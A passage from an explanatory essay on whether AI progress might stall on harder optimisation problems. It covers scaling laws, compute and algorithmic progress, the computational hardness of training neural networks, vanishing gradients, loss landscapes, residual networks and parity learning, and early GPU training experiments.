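# Will AI progress stall on harder optimisation problems?

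## The argument for a stall, and what "harder" means

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers train neural networks, large mathematical functions with adjustable settings, on examples instead of writing rules by hand. Its main methods are decades old. Around 2010 they began to overtake rival approaches to speech and image recognition, and today they underlie systems that hold conversations, write software and solve advanced mathematical problems. A common explanation for the boom is that the methods had always been good enough and had lacked only computing power and data. Three machine-learning researchers told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, much the same in spring 2015. *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt*, the foundation's record of the discussion, notes that convolutional networks, the kind behind the advances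 in image recognition, had existed for more than twenty years and that researchers had recently made them much larger.

If that explanation is right, progress may depend on inputs that cannot grow for ever. Some observers infer that AI will slow or stall once those inputs grow more slowly, or once the remaining problems need more than the inputs can supply. A few expect a repeat of the AI winter of the 1980s, when funding and interest collapsed. The inference combines several claims, and the people who make it use "harder" to mean different things.

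### Training as an optimisation problem

An optimisation problem is the task of finding, among many candidates, the one that scores best on a stated measure. Training a neural network is such a task. The network passes its input, such as the pixel values of an image, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, which are the model's parameters, and then applies a simple non-linear function. Every possible setting of the weights is a candidate, and the measure is the loss, a number for how wrong the model's predictions are. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of one quarter gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of one half gives about 0.69.

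Nobody can try every setting of billions of parameters. Engineers use gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters repeatedly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

new θ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the parameters, L is the loss, ∇L is its slope in each direction, and η is the learning rate, which scales the step. Take a model with one parameter w and the loss (w − 3)². Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the slope is −6, so w moves to 0.6 and the loss drops from 9 to 5.76. The next step takes w to 1.08 and the loss to about 3.69. Each step uses only the slope at the current parameter values, with no information about the loss elsewhere.

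Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train, run or experiment with a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, which would take a machine doing a trillion operations a second about three million years. The report puts recent growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year, and growth in training data at about 2.5-fold.

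A scaling law is a formula, fitted to data, for how loss or performance changes as compute, data or model size grows. These laws have held over a millionfold range of model sizes. But they are observed patterns that are not guaranteed to continue, and they predict technical scores, not usefulness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

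Better methods count separately as algorithmic progress, meaning improvement that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also measures it as extra capability from a fixed amount of compute. If efficiency triples each year, a result that takes 900 units of compute today will take 300 next year and 100 the year after. This progress comes from research effort, meaning the researchers, AI assistance and experimental compute that laboratories use to find better methods. Experimental compute is the compute used to try out ideas, as opposed to the final training run.

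Loss is a poor guide to what a system can do, so many forecasts use the time horizon instead. This is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, devised the measure for software tasks. According to its figures, the 50% horizon rose from a few seconds in 2019 to about two and a half hours in 2025, when the 80% horizon was under half an hour.

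### The argument in steps

Written out, the case for a stall runs as follows.

1. The gains since about 2010 came mainly from growth in compute, data and research effort.
2. Those inputs cannot go on growing at the same rate.
3. The problems that remain need more of each input per unit of progress.
4. So progress will slow down or stop.

The conclusion needs all three premises. If the gains had come from ideas that a few people can test on a modest machine, a shortage of chips would do little to slow progress. If inputs did drive the gains but can keep growing as before, developers could keep supplying the increasing amounts that progress requires, as they have so far.

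The premise about rising needs requires more care, because a mild form of it has been true throughout the boom. Under a typical scaling law, each further improvement of a given size takes some multiple of the compute used for the last one. If that multiple were ten, to take an invented number, compute that grew tenfold a year would allow one improvement a year, compute that grew about 3.2-fold a year would allow one every two years, and constant compute would allow none. If every improvement took the same amount of compute, a flat yearly supply would be enough for steady progress. With a constant multiple, slower growth in inputs therefore slows progress. Progress would stop only if inputs stopped growing or the multiple itself kept rising.

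Someone who accepts that compute drove past progress may just as well conclude that more compute will drive further progress. The foundation behind the 2015 conversation took roughly this position a year later. Coefficient Giving's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* calls better hardware a key factor in the success of deep learning. It also says that unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data) might prove very difficult and bring a "dramatic slowdown", but that there is no reason to expect one with confidence.

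Arguments about supply rest instead on budgets and factories. Asya Bergal's 2020 talk, *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, started from an estimate that compute in the largest experiments had grown 11.5-fold a year since 2012, mostly because developers spent more. A 2018 experiment had cost roughly $10 million, and four more years of growth at that rate, through spending alone, would raise the cost to about $200 billion, or about 1% of US GDP. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also argued that the growth could not last long, because of the expense, the limited supply of AI chips and the difficulty of managing traffic among so many processors. Bergal thought better algorithms might make up for slower growth in compute, and left open whether progress would stall.

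Whether they could depends on how far one input can replace another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the more strongly inputs complement each other, the more a shortage of one limits the value of the rest. Some evidence suggests that compute and algorithms complement each other in this way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of its estimated efficiency gains from 2012 to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. The figure is extrapolated from experiments. If it is even roughly right, some of the algorithmic progress that seems independent of compute would stop if compute stopped growing, which considerably strengthens the case for a slowdown.

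### Two early statements of the case

In 2011, a year before the neural network AlexNet made deep learning famous, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They were responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that exponential progress would carry machine intelligence far beyond the human level by about 2045. Allen and Greaves argued that faster hardware was no use without much better software, which would require either a detailed understanding of the brain or a new kind of machine intelligence built from scratch. They thought both routes faced what they called a complexity brake. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, they argued, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more often they have to revise their earlier theories (passages reproduced in Wladawsky-Berger,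 2015). They wrote that this kind of progress "doesn't happen on a reliable exponential growth curve".

The article gives no numbers for any of this. *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (AI Impacts, 2015), which reconstructs the argument point by point, objects that without measured rates of progress one cannot tell whether a slow field with far to go will miss a particular date. The argument also depends on the assumption that capable software has to come from a scientific theory of cognition. If engineers can improve a network by making it larger and training it on more data, without anyone understanding the result, then the brake may slow the science of the mind without slowing AI much.

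Five years later, the AI researcher Toby Walsh made the case more mathematically in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He argued against runaway growth, in which machines improve themselves exponentially fast. He still expected super-human AI within 30 or 40 years, so his argument supports slower progress rather than a stall. AI systems, he wrote, have usually shown diminishing returns, with easy gains at the start and great difficulty afterwards. A system might improve itself infinitely many times and still gain little. If the first improvement adds half the system's original intelligence, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, its intelligence never more than doubles (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … approaches 2).

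The arithmetic is correct, but the ceiling comes from the choice of series. If the gains instead shrink as ½, ⅓, ¼, ⅕ and so on, returns still diminish at every step, but the total eventually passes any limit, though it takes more than twelve thousand steps to reach ten times its starting value. Diminishing returns can therefore lead to either a ceiling or a long slowdown. Which one occurs depends on how fast the returns diminish, and Walsh gives no measurement of that.

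Walsh added two obstacles. He adopted the complexity brake, remarking that problems may become difficult faster than AI systems improve. He also appealed to computational complexity, the branch of mathematics that studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size. An AI system could run into one of these obstacles without meeting the others.

### Four senses of "harder"

A problem may be harder because there are more possibilities to search. The standard example is a salesman who must visit each of n cities once and return to the start by the shortest route. There are (n − 1)!/2 different round trips if direction does not matter. Ten cities give 181,440 trips, and a computer that checks a billion trips a second would take less than a thousandth of a second to check them all. Twenty cities give about 6 × 10¹⁶, and the same computer would take almost two years. A computer a thousand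 times faster could manage 22 cities in that time, but not 23. The number of possibilities grows exponentially or faster as the problem gets larger, which computer scientists call combinatorial explosion.

These figures are for checking every trip, which is seldom the only method. Twenty numbers can be arranged in more than 2 × 10¹⁸ orders, but a computer can sort them with fewer than a hundred comparisons because each comparison rules out many orders at once. The size of a search space matters when the problem has no structure of that kind to exploit. Walsh similarly concedes that complexity results mostly concern the worst case, while AI relies on rules of thumb that often work in practice. But he maintains that for some classes of problem no good approximation will be within reach.

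A different difficulty arises when gradient descent cannot reduce the loss. A good setting of the parameters may exist, but the slope at the current point is close to zero, or it leads to a local minimum, where every small step raises the loss. Using more compute to take more steps then doesn't help. This problem is hard to diagnose because the loss can also stop falling for two reasons that are not, strictly, failures of optimisation: the network may be too small, or the data may contain noise that no model could predict.

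Progress may also stall for lack of feedback. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns from a reward for the outcomes of its own attempts, so it needs some attempts to succeed and some way to recognise that they did. If a task has 50 steps and the system has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it completes the whole task about once in 200 attempts. With 100 steps, it succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, and almost all of the computation produces no reward. The reward may also arrive months later, or come from a judge who is often mistaken. Mathematics and programming largely avoid the problem of mistaken judges because a program can check an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts them with strategic planning and forming scientific hypotheses, where checking is difficult or impossible and models that train on their own output risk compounding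 their errors.

Finally, discoveries may take more research effort. A laboratory would then need more people, more experiments or more AI assistance to find the next improvement of a given size. Allen and Greaves meant this kind of difficulty.

People often use evidence about one of these difficulties in arguments about another, where it may be irrelevant. The board game Go has far more possible games than any computer could enumerate, yet in March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in four games out of five. Go is an enormous search problem, but its feedback is ideal because every game ends with a definite winner and a computer can play millions of them. Choosing between two long-term plans for a company involves only two candidates, but the result may take perhaps ten years to arrive. AlphaGo's success is therefore weak evidence about the second task. Similarly,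 a theorem about how long it takes to find the shortest route in the worst case gives little reason to think that researchers will run out of ideas.

### Stall, slowdown and winter

A stall is progress close to zero for years, whereas a slowdown is progress that continues at a lower rate. The OECD treats them as separate scenarios for 2030 in work that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* incorporates. Its precedent for a stall is passenger aircraft, whose speeds rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. For a slowdown, it uses antibiotic discovery, which was most productive from the 1940s to the 1960s and continued more slowly once researchers had exhausted the easier finds. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* includes trajectories in which progress slows, continues or takes off, but none in which it stops.

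A formal version of the argument leads to a slowdown. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write Y for the time horizon, C for training compute, E for experimental compute and A for the quality of algorithms, and assume that

Y = F(AC) and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ, with β and λ greater than zero.

The time horizon depends on compute multiplied by algorithmic quality, A, and experimental compute improves algorithms. Since β is positive, a given amount of experimental compute raises A by a smaller percentage the higher A already is, so ideas get harder to find. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of experimental compute. The time horizon and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this Whitfill and colleagues derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving compute growth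 would also halve growth in the time horizon.

In this model, progress would not stall even if compute stopped growing. With E constant, the second equation makes A grow as a power of elapsed time, t^(1/β), so A keeps doubling, though each doubling takes longer than the one before.

The result depends on the assumption that experimental compute is the only bottleneck in research, which Whitfill and colleagues call contestable. It rules out AI systems speeding up research without additional hardware. They also checked the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, within which training methods stay the same while compute varies. The time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, with some levelling off at the highest levels of compute. This is possibly because the Llama models all trained on the same text whatever their size, so the balance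 between data and model size shifted as compute rose. When the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, a straight line fitted the results better. They do not regard the test as decisive. If the levelling off is real, each doubling of the horizon would take a larger multiple of compute than the last.

What counts as a slowdown also depends on how progress is measured. Walsh points out that exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and scores on a test where models already get close to 100% will stall whatever the models can do elsewhere.

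An AI winter is a period of sharply reduced funding for and interest in AI after it has failed to meet expectations. A winter can begin while methods are still improving, if they improve less than investors expected, and the loss of funding can then slow technical progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that frontier training runs already cost around $500 million in compute, and companies that fail to earn such sums back may cut their spending sharply. A stall can happen without these cuts, because companies can keep funding a method that has stopped producing gains.

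Optimisation theory can show which training problems no efficient method can solve in the worst case. The record of 2009 to 2012 can show which inputs were missing before the boom, and scaling experiments can measure how much each input contributes. Estimates of research productivity can show whether an improvement takes more effort than it used to. Experiments on harder tasks can show how training copes with poor feedback and large searches. Past predictions can show how well arguments of this type have held up, and projections of supply can indicate when growth in the inputs might slow. The history of the 1980s can show what it took for disappointment to turn into an AI winter.

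## Theory: is training a neural network an intractable optimisation problem?

By the late 1980s researchers knew how to compute the slope of a multilayer network's loss, but had trouble getting good results with it. According to O'Reilly's *The hard thing about deep learning*, the difficulty of optimising deep networks kept them out of mainstream use for decades and contributed to their decline in the 1990s and 2000s. Researchers were pessimistic partly because of experience and partly because of mathematical proofs. The proofs still stand, so people who expect harder optimisation problems to stall AI progress can cite them.

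### A proof that training can be intractable

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988), Blum and Rivest studied a tiny network with n inputs, two hidden nodes that each receive all the inputs, and one output node that receives the hidden nodes' outputs. Each node switches on if the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds make the network give the right answer for every example in a given list.

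NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows as a power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³, rather than exponentially. Training this network is in NP because a computer can check a proposed set of weights by running the examples through the network and comparing the answers. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP, including the travelling salesman problem (is there a round trip through every city shorter than a given length?). Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, but this is unproven.

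The proof turns a puzzle about dividing a set into a training problem. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no group of friends on a list sits entirely at one table. Blum and Rivest make each guest an example with a negative answer and each group of friends an example with a positive answer. Each hidden node separates the possible inputs with a flat boundary. Guests beyond the first node's boundary sit at the first table, and guests beyond the second node's boundary sit at the second. If one table held a complete group, its boundary would also cut off that group's positive example, and the network would get it wrong. Weights that fit all the examples therefore amount to a valid seating plan, so finding them is at least as hard as finding the plan. (A few extra examples rule out other kinds of solution.)

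Settling for an approximate answer doesn't avoid the difficulty in the worst case. J. Stephen Judd, whose work Blum and Rivest extended, had shown that for some networks, getting even two-thirds of the examples right is NP-complete. More recently, Abrahamsen et al. proved in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that the general training problem is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Experts expect that problem to be harder than anything in NP.

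All of these results concern the worst case. They imply that, unless fast methods exist for every problem in NP, any given training method will fail or take too long on some sets of examples as n grows, but not that photographs or sentences are among those sets. The results also assume a network fixed in advance, and a larger model can be easy to train where a smaller one is intractable. Blum and Rivest gave an example. In one variant of their network, the output is positive when exactly one of the two hidden nodes is on, and training remains NP-complete. But a single node can classify any examples that this network can, provided it also receives the product of every pair of inputs. With 50 inputs, that means roughly 1,300 numbers instead of 50, and linear programming can find the weights efficiently.

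### Poor minima and vanishing gradients

Engineers had more immediate reasons for doubt. With a single node and a suitable loss function, the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so any local minimum (a point that no small step can improve) is the best point overall. Extra layers remove this guarantee. Gradient descent might settle in a local minimum far above the lowest loss, and an engineer with a poor result could not tell whether a better one existed. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) recall in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* that the small networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s converged unreliably. Multilayer networks got a reputation for being finicky, which helped turn the field towards simpler methods with convex losses, such as kernel machines.

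Deep networks had another problem, which comes from how backpropagation computes the slope. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards, multiplying the error signal at each layer by a weight and by the slope of that layer's non-linear function. Networks of the time often used the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose slope is never more than 0.25. Hochreiter first analysed the consequences in his 1991 diploma thesis and later set them out in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*.

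In a chain of layers with one node each and every weight set to 1, each layer multiplies the error signal by at most 0.25. Less than a thousandth of the signal is left after five layers, less than a millionth after ten, and less than a trillionth after twenty, so the first layers hardly change while the last ones learn normally.

Larger weights don't solve this, because they push the sigmoid towards its flat ends. A weight above 4 could make the product exceed 1, but a weight of 8 on an input of 1 gives a slope of about 0.0003, so the layer multiplies the signal by less than 0.003. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it enlarges the steps of early and late layers alike.

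Hochreiter worked on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and feed their state into the next step. A signal sent back 100 steps is multiplied as many times as it would be in a network of 100 layers. In one comparison, a network had to remember the first symbol of a sequence until the end. One conventional method succeeded in up to 78% of trials with a delay of four steps, but never with a delay of ten, even after five million training sequences.

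Bengio, Simard and Frasconi found in 1994 that the difficulty involves a trade-off between learning efficiently by gradient descent and retaining information for long periods. To store something reliably, a network must keep it in a state that small disturbances barely affect, but such a state also passes back almost no slope. *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-term Dependencies*, a follow-up, traces the problem to a product of matrices, one for each time step, which is the many-node version of the multiplication above.

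By 1997, Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had an answer, the long short-term memory (LSTM), which contains special units through which the error signal flows back at constant strength. It learned the task with a delay of 100 steps in every trial, after about 5,000 sequences. The conventional network that failed at the same delay had 10,404 weights and the LSTM had 10,504, so size cannot explain the difference.

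### Why large networks train anyway

The fear of local minima comes partly from intuitions about low-dimensional landscapes, where valleys without an exit are common. A network may have millions of directions in which to move, and a point where the slope is zero is a local minimum only if the loss curves upwards in all of them. If the loss were equally likely to curve upwards or downwards in each direction, independently of the others, the chance of that would be about one in a thousand for ten directions and one in 10³⁰ for a hundred.

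The directions of a real loss are not independent, but Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from statistical physics in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014). In typical random functions of many variables, almost every zero-slope point with a high loss is a saddle point, which curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Almost all local minima have a loss close to the lowest possible. Dauphin and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on reduced versions of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image collections. They located zero-slope points with Newton's method, which converges on both minima and saddle points. Points with a higher loss had a larger share of directions that curved downwards.

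Saddle points still slow training down. Suppose the loss is 5x² − y², which has a saddle where x and y are both zero, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance in the y direction by 1.2, so a run that starts 0.001 away from the saddle needs 38 steps to get one unit away. If the downward curvature is a hundred times weaker, the run needs about 3,500 steps. The loss barely changes for most of that time, and an engineer could easily mistake the plateau for a local minimum and stop. More compute helps here, unlike at a true local minimum.

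Choromanska and colleagues gave a reason why size should help. They compared the loss of a network to the energy of a spin glass, a physical model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. Mathematicians had already worked out where the minima of a spin glass lie. In the model, the lowest minima occupy a narrow band just above the lowest loss, and the number of minima outside the band falls exponentially as the network grows. A small network has a real chance of ending up in a poor minimum. Finding the lowest point becomes harder with size, but Choromanska and colleagues consider this irrelevant in practice, because a network at that point often fits accidents of the training data and does worse on new examples.

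The comparison relies on assumptions that they call "possibly unrealistic". Each input reaches the output by many paths through the network. Its value is the same on every path, but the model treats it as a separate random number on each. In the model, every path is also equally likely to be active, whatever the input. Their simulations of actual networks nevertheless behaved much like the model. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, later removed the restriction to one type of non-linear function, and report both strengths and weaknesses in the spin-glass approach. The comparison is better regarded as a plausible explanation of why large networks train well than as a proof.

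For some very wide networks, there are proofs that a path leads from any non-optimal setting of the parameters to a lower loss, without the loss rising along the way. But *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) points out that these proofs require an extreme excess of parameters. If size does make training easier, the growth in compute helped in two ways, since larger networks could represent more and were less likely to get stuck. That would support the view that the old methods had mostly lacked computing power.

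### An obstacle that more compute did not remove

By 2015, better starting weights and normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, had largely dealt with vanishing gradients in networks of a few dozen layers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) examined a different failure in plain networks, which stack one layer on another. When trained to classify the images in CIFAR-10, a 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one, even on the images it had trained on.

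Overfitting cannot explain this, because an overfitted network does well on its training data. A lack of capacity cannot explain it either, because the 56-layer network could match the 20-layer one exactly by copying its layers and having the other 36 pass their input through unchanged. Settings at least as good as the 20-layer network's therefore existed, but gradient descent did not find them.

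Kaiming He and colleagues changed what the layers had to learn. In a plain network, a block of layers turns its input x into an output F(x). In a residual network, a shortcut adds the input back, so the output is F(x) + x. To pass a signal through unchanged, a residual block only has to reduce its weights to zero, whereas a plain block has to reproduce x through several non-linear layers. The shortcut has no parameters and adds almost no computation.

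The group compared both designs on ImageNet, using 1.28 million labelled photographs for training. These are the percentages of validation images for which the network's first guess was wrong:

| Depth | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 layers | 28.54 | 25.03 |

Processing an image takes about 1.8 billion operations in an 18-layer network and 3.6 billion in a 34-layer one. Without shortcuts, the 34-layer network did slightly worse despite using twice the computation. When both networks had shortcuts, the deeper one's error was almost three percentage points lower than the shallower one's. Kaiming He and colleagues went on to train a residual network with 152 layers.

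"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" does not fully explain why plain networks fail. A shortcut adds 1 to the slope of each block, which would rescue a fading error signal, but the gradients in the plain networks had not faded. The paper conjectures that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly. If so, a much larger computing budget would have allowed little extra depth. Someone extrapolating from plain networks in 2015 might reasonably have concluded that the method had reached its limit at a few dozen layers. They would have been wrong, because shortcuts made deeper networks trainable without new hardware. The table also fits the suggestion that compute and algorithms complement each other, since the shortcut made almost no difference at 18 layers but helped a great deal at 34.

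### Parity, a problem that stays hard

Some problems have remained hard even with larger networks and better designs. In the parity problem, someone secretly picks k positions in a string of n bits. Each training example is a random string labelled by whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even, and the task is to predict the labels of new strings. With n = 50, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions when k is 3 and 15,890,700 when k is 6, few enough for a computer to check every one against the examples. When k is 25, there are more than 10¹⁴.

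Gradient descent does poorly on this problem because a partly correct guess scores no better than an entirely wrong one. Suppose the secret positions are 1, 2 and 3, and the current guess is 1, 2 and 4. The guess produces the right label whenever bits 3 and 4 are equal, which is half the time. A guess with no correct positions is also right half the time.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, calculated how much the gradient depends on the secret. They allowed secret sets of any size, which gives 2ⁿ candidates, and proved that the variance of the gradient across the candidates is at most

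G² / 2ⁿ

where G limits how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. For 30 bits the divisor is about a billion. At any fixed setting of the parameters, the gradient is then almost identical whichever set is the right one, and following it brings the network no closer to the secret. The bound applies to every architecture, so a deeper or wider network is no remedy. In their experiment, a network with one hidden layer did worse as the strings got longer, and at around 30 bits it did no better than chance after a reasonable time.

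Gradient descent works when there are only a few secret positions, but it needs many steps. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on strings of up to 30 bits with up to four secret positions, and all of them could learn the task within 100,000 steps. Some also learned it for 50-bit strings with three secret positions. For strings of n bits with k secret positions, the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k, which is close to the theoretical minimum for methods of this type. The exponent increased on larger problems, and wider networks needed fewer steps only up to a point.

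In most of these runs, the error showed no visible improvement for a long time and then dropped suddenly. The weights on the secret positions had been growing all along without affecting the loss or the error. If the networks had instead been guessing at random until they got lucky, some of the million trials would have succeeded unusually early, but none did. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that training has stalled.

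For n = 50, adding a fourth, fifth and sixth secret position multiplies the number of candidate sets by about 12, 9 and 7.5 respectively. If the compute needed for training rose in proportion, and available compute grew fivefold a year, progress would slow but not stall, with one more position becoming learnable every 15 to 18 months.

Parity is also much harder for gradient descent than for some other algorithms. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving systems of linear equations, finds the secret set from about n examples. It fails when some labels are wrong. Researchers believe every algorithm then needs a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k, and cryptographers have based several encryption schemes on that belief.

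### What newer theory adds

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, pointed out that the 2017 bound does not prove that gradient descent can never learn parity, because a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the secret from the gradients on individual examples. The older theorems also showed only that each method fails on some secret set, but in practice networks fail even on the most obvious set, which contains every position.

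*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) explains this failure for networks with one hidden layer and standard random starting weights. Such a network needs only k + 1 hidden nodes to compute the parity of k bits perfectly. Yet gradient descent with small random disturbances takes a number of steps exponential in k to make meaningful progress, because the gradients are so small that the disturbances dominate and the parameters wander. The result depends on the design of the network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a suitable LSTM can learn the parity of all the bits, and theorists have devised contrived networks in which gradient descent carries out Gaussian elimination.

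*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) shows that this weakness extends beyond parity to any family of functions in which a randomly chosen member's outputs at two different inputs are almost independent. The exception is when the inputs are chosen favourably, which is how recent attacks on learning with errors, a problem used in cryptography, improve the gradient.

Furman and colleagues asked how such failures can occur without bad minima. They studied tree tensor networks, simplified models in which each node of a tree combines the signals from its branches by multiplication and addition. These models can represent parity, which gradient descent cannot learn efficiently. Even so, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is a global one, provided the model can represent the target. They suggest that the difficulty comes from extremely flat saddle points. Near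 an ordinary saddle, a move of 0.1 in the best direction lowers the loss by about 0.1², or 0.01. For the parity of 30 bits, the exponent at a half-learned solution is at least 15 rather than 2, so the same move lowers the loss by roughly 10⁻¹⁵ at most.

This makes the 2014 results somewhat less reassuring, because a network can fail to learn even when the landscape has no bad minima. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had blamed uninformative gradients rather than saddle points, but the explanations overlap, since in both the loss is almost flat where the search most needs direction. Flat saddles may also explain why other problems are hard, or why the networks that companies train sometimes fail, but this is still a conjecture.

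### Do useful problems resemble parity?

Ordinary neural networks can represent parity too, yet they learn to recognise faces and translate languages. Furman and colleagues infer that practical problems must have some property that worst-case problems lack. One possibility is that the parts of a practical problem are informative on their own. Learning to detect edges helps a network recognise a face, whereas finding two of the three correct positions doesn't help it predict parity.

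Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed this with a visual version of the task. Each example consisted of k small images of a straight line sloping up or down, and the answer was the parity of the slopes. One network was trained on the final answer alone and took 20,000 training steps to learn the task. Another was also given the correct slope for every image and took only 2,500. With larger k, the first network made no progress at all. The slopes made the problem learnable by giving the network feedback on each part. Rare rewards are such a concern in reinforcement learning because they don't provide this feedback.

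Some useful problems lack informative parts. A good cipher should give an attacker no hint that most of a guessed key is right, so gradient descent's success at translation is no reason to expect it to break ciphers. We don't know whether drug design, mathematical research or running a company also lack informative parts. Barak and colleagues leave open how far real tasks, including language and programming, contain searches like parity. Even where they do, a network doesn't have to perform the search itself. For example, a network that has learned to write programs could solve noise-free parity by writing a Gaussian elimination routine.

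Theory therefore supports only part of the argument for a stall. There are proofs that gradient descent fails on some problems however large the network is, and that on others the computation it needs rises steeply with problem size. But theory cannot establish that the problems AI developers still want to solve are among these. That depends on the structure of those problems and on whether researchers can find a better way to pose them.

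## What changed between 2009 and 2012: hardware, data or ideas?

In 1995 Vladimir Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using large neural networks trained with backpropagation. He was the leading proponent of support vector machines, then the main rival to neural networks. Larry Jackel, who ran a research group at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 theorists would understand why large networks worked well on large datasets. Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped popularise backpropagation in the 1980s, described both bets in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*. He said both men were wrong because computers had been too slow and datasets too small for large networks to work well.

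If Hinton is right, most of the field mistook a shortage of data and computing power for a flaw in the method. Some experiments from 2009 to 2012 offer a way to check this, because they changed the hardware but barely changed the method.

### Training on graphics cards

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip designed to draw images on a screen. It has many small cores that work in parallel, and a typical card in 2008 had 240. Training a neural network is largely matrix multiplication, which a GPU can split into thousands of small calculations and run at the same time. By 2008, limits on power were holding back the speed of single processor cores, so parallel work was the main way to get more computation.

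Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) measured the benefit in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*. They trained two existing kinds of model that learn from unlabelled data. A deep belief network learns the patterns in its input one layer at a time. Sparse coding describes each input as a combination of a few building blocks, such as the pen strokes that make up a handwritten letter. Published deep belief networks had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, and they wanted to train one with 100 million. The table compares one graphics card with a dual-core processor.

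| Model | Processor | Graphics card | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of a deep belief network, 0.6 million parameters | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13-fold |
| One layer of a deep belief network, 45 million parameters | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73-fold |
| Layer of overlapping image patches, 54 million parameters | 18 hours | 1.8 hours | 10-fold |
| Sparse coding, few active blocks | 191 seconds | 37 seconds | 5-fold |
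| Sparse coding, many active blocks | 854 seconds | 56 seconds | 15-fold |

The times for deep belief networks and image patches are for a million examples, and those for sparse coding are for 5,000. At these rates, training the 45-million-parameter layer on ten million examples would take two weeks on the processor and less than five hours on the graphics card.

The learning rule for the deep belief networks dated from 2002, so nearly all of that speed-up came from the hardware and from programming it well. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, but the card spent only 0.5% of that time calculating and the rest moving numbers in and out of its memory. The group therefore kept the parameters on the card throughout training. The speed-ups for sparse coding came from both the hardware and a new algorithm that the group devised to run well in parallel.

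Raina and colleagues measured running time and did not test whether the larger models were more accurate. They only argued that larger models might perform much better.

### An old method with forty times the speed

A year later, a group in Switzerland made the missing measurement of accuracy. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) tested whether plain multilayer networks failed on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits or just needed more training time than anyone had given them.

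Almost everything in the experiment was old. The group trained networks without convolutional layers, using ordinary backpropagation, random starting weights and an S-shaped function whose exact form came from a 1998 paper. Before each pass, they used a technique published in 2003 to stretch, rotate and distort the 60,000 training images afresh, so they rarely trained a network on the same image twice. The new element was the graphics card, which ran backpropagation about 40 times faster than the computer's processor.

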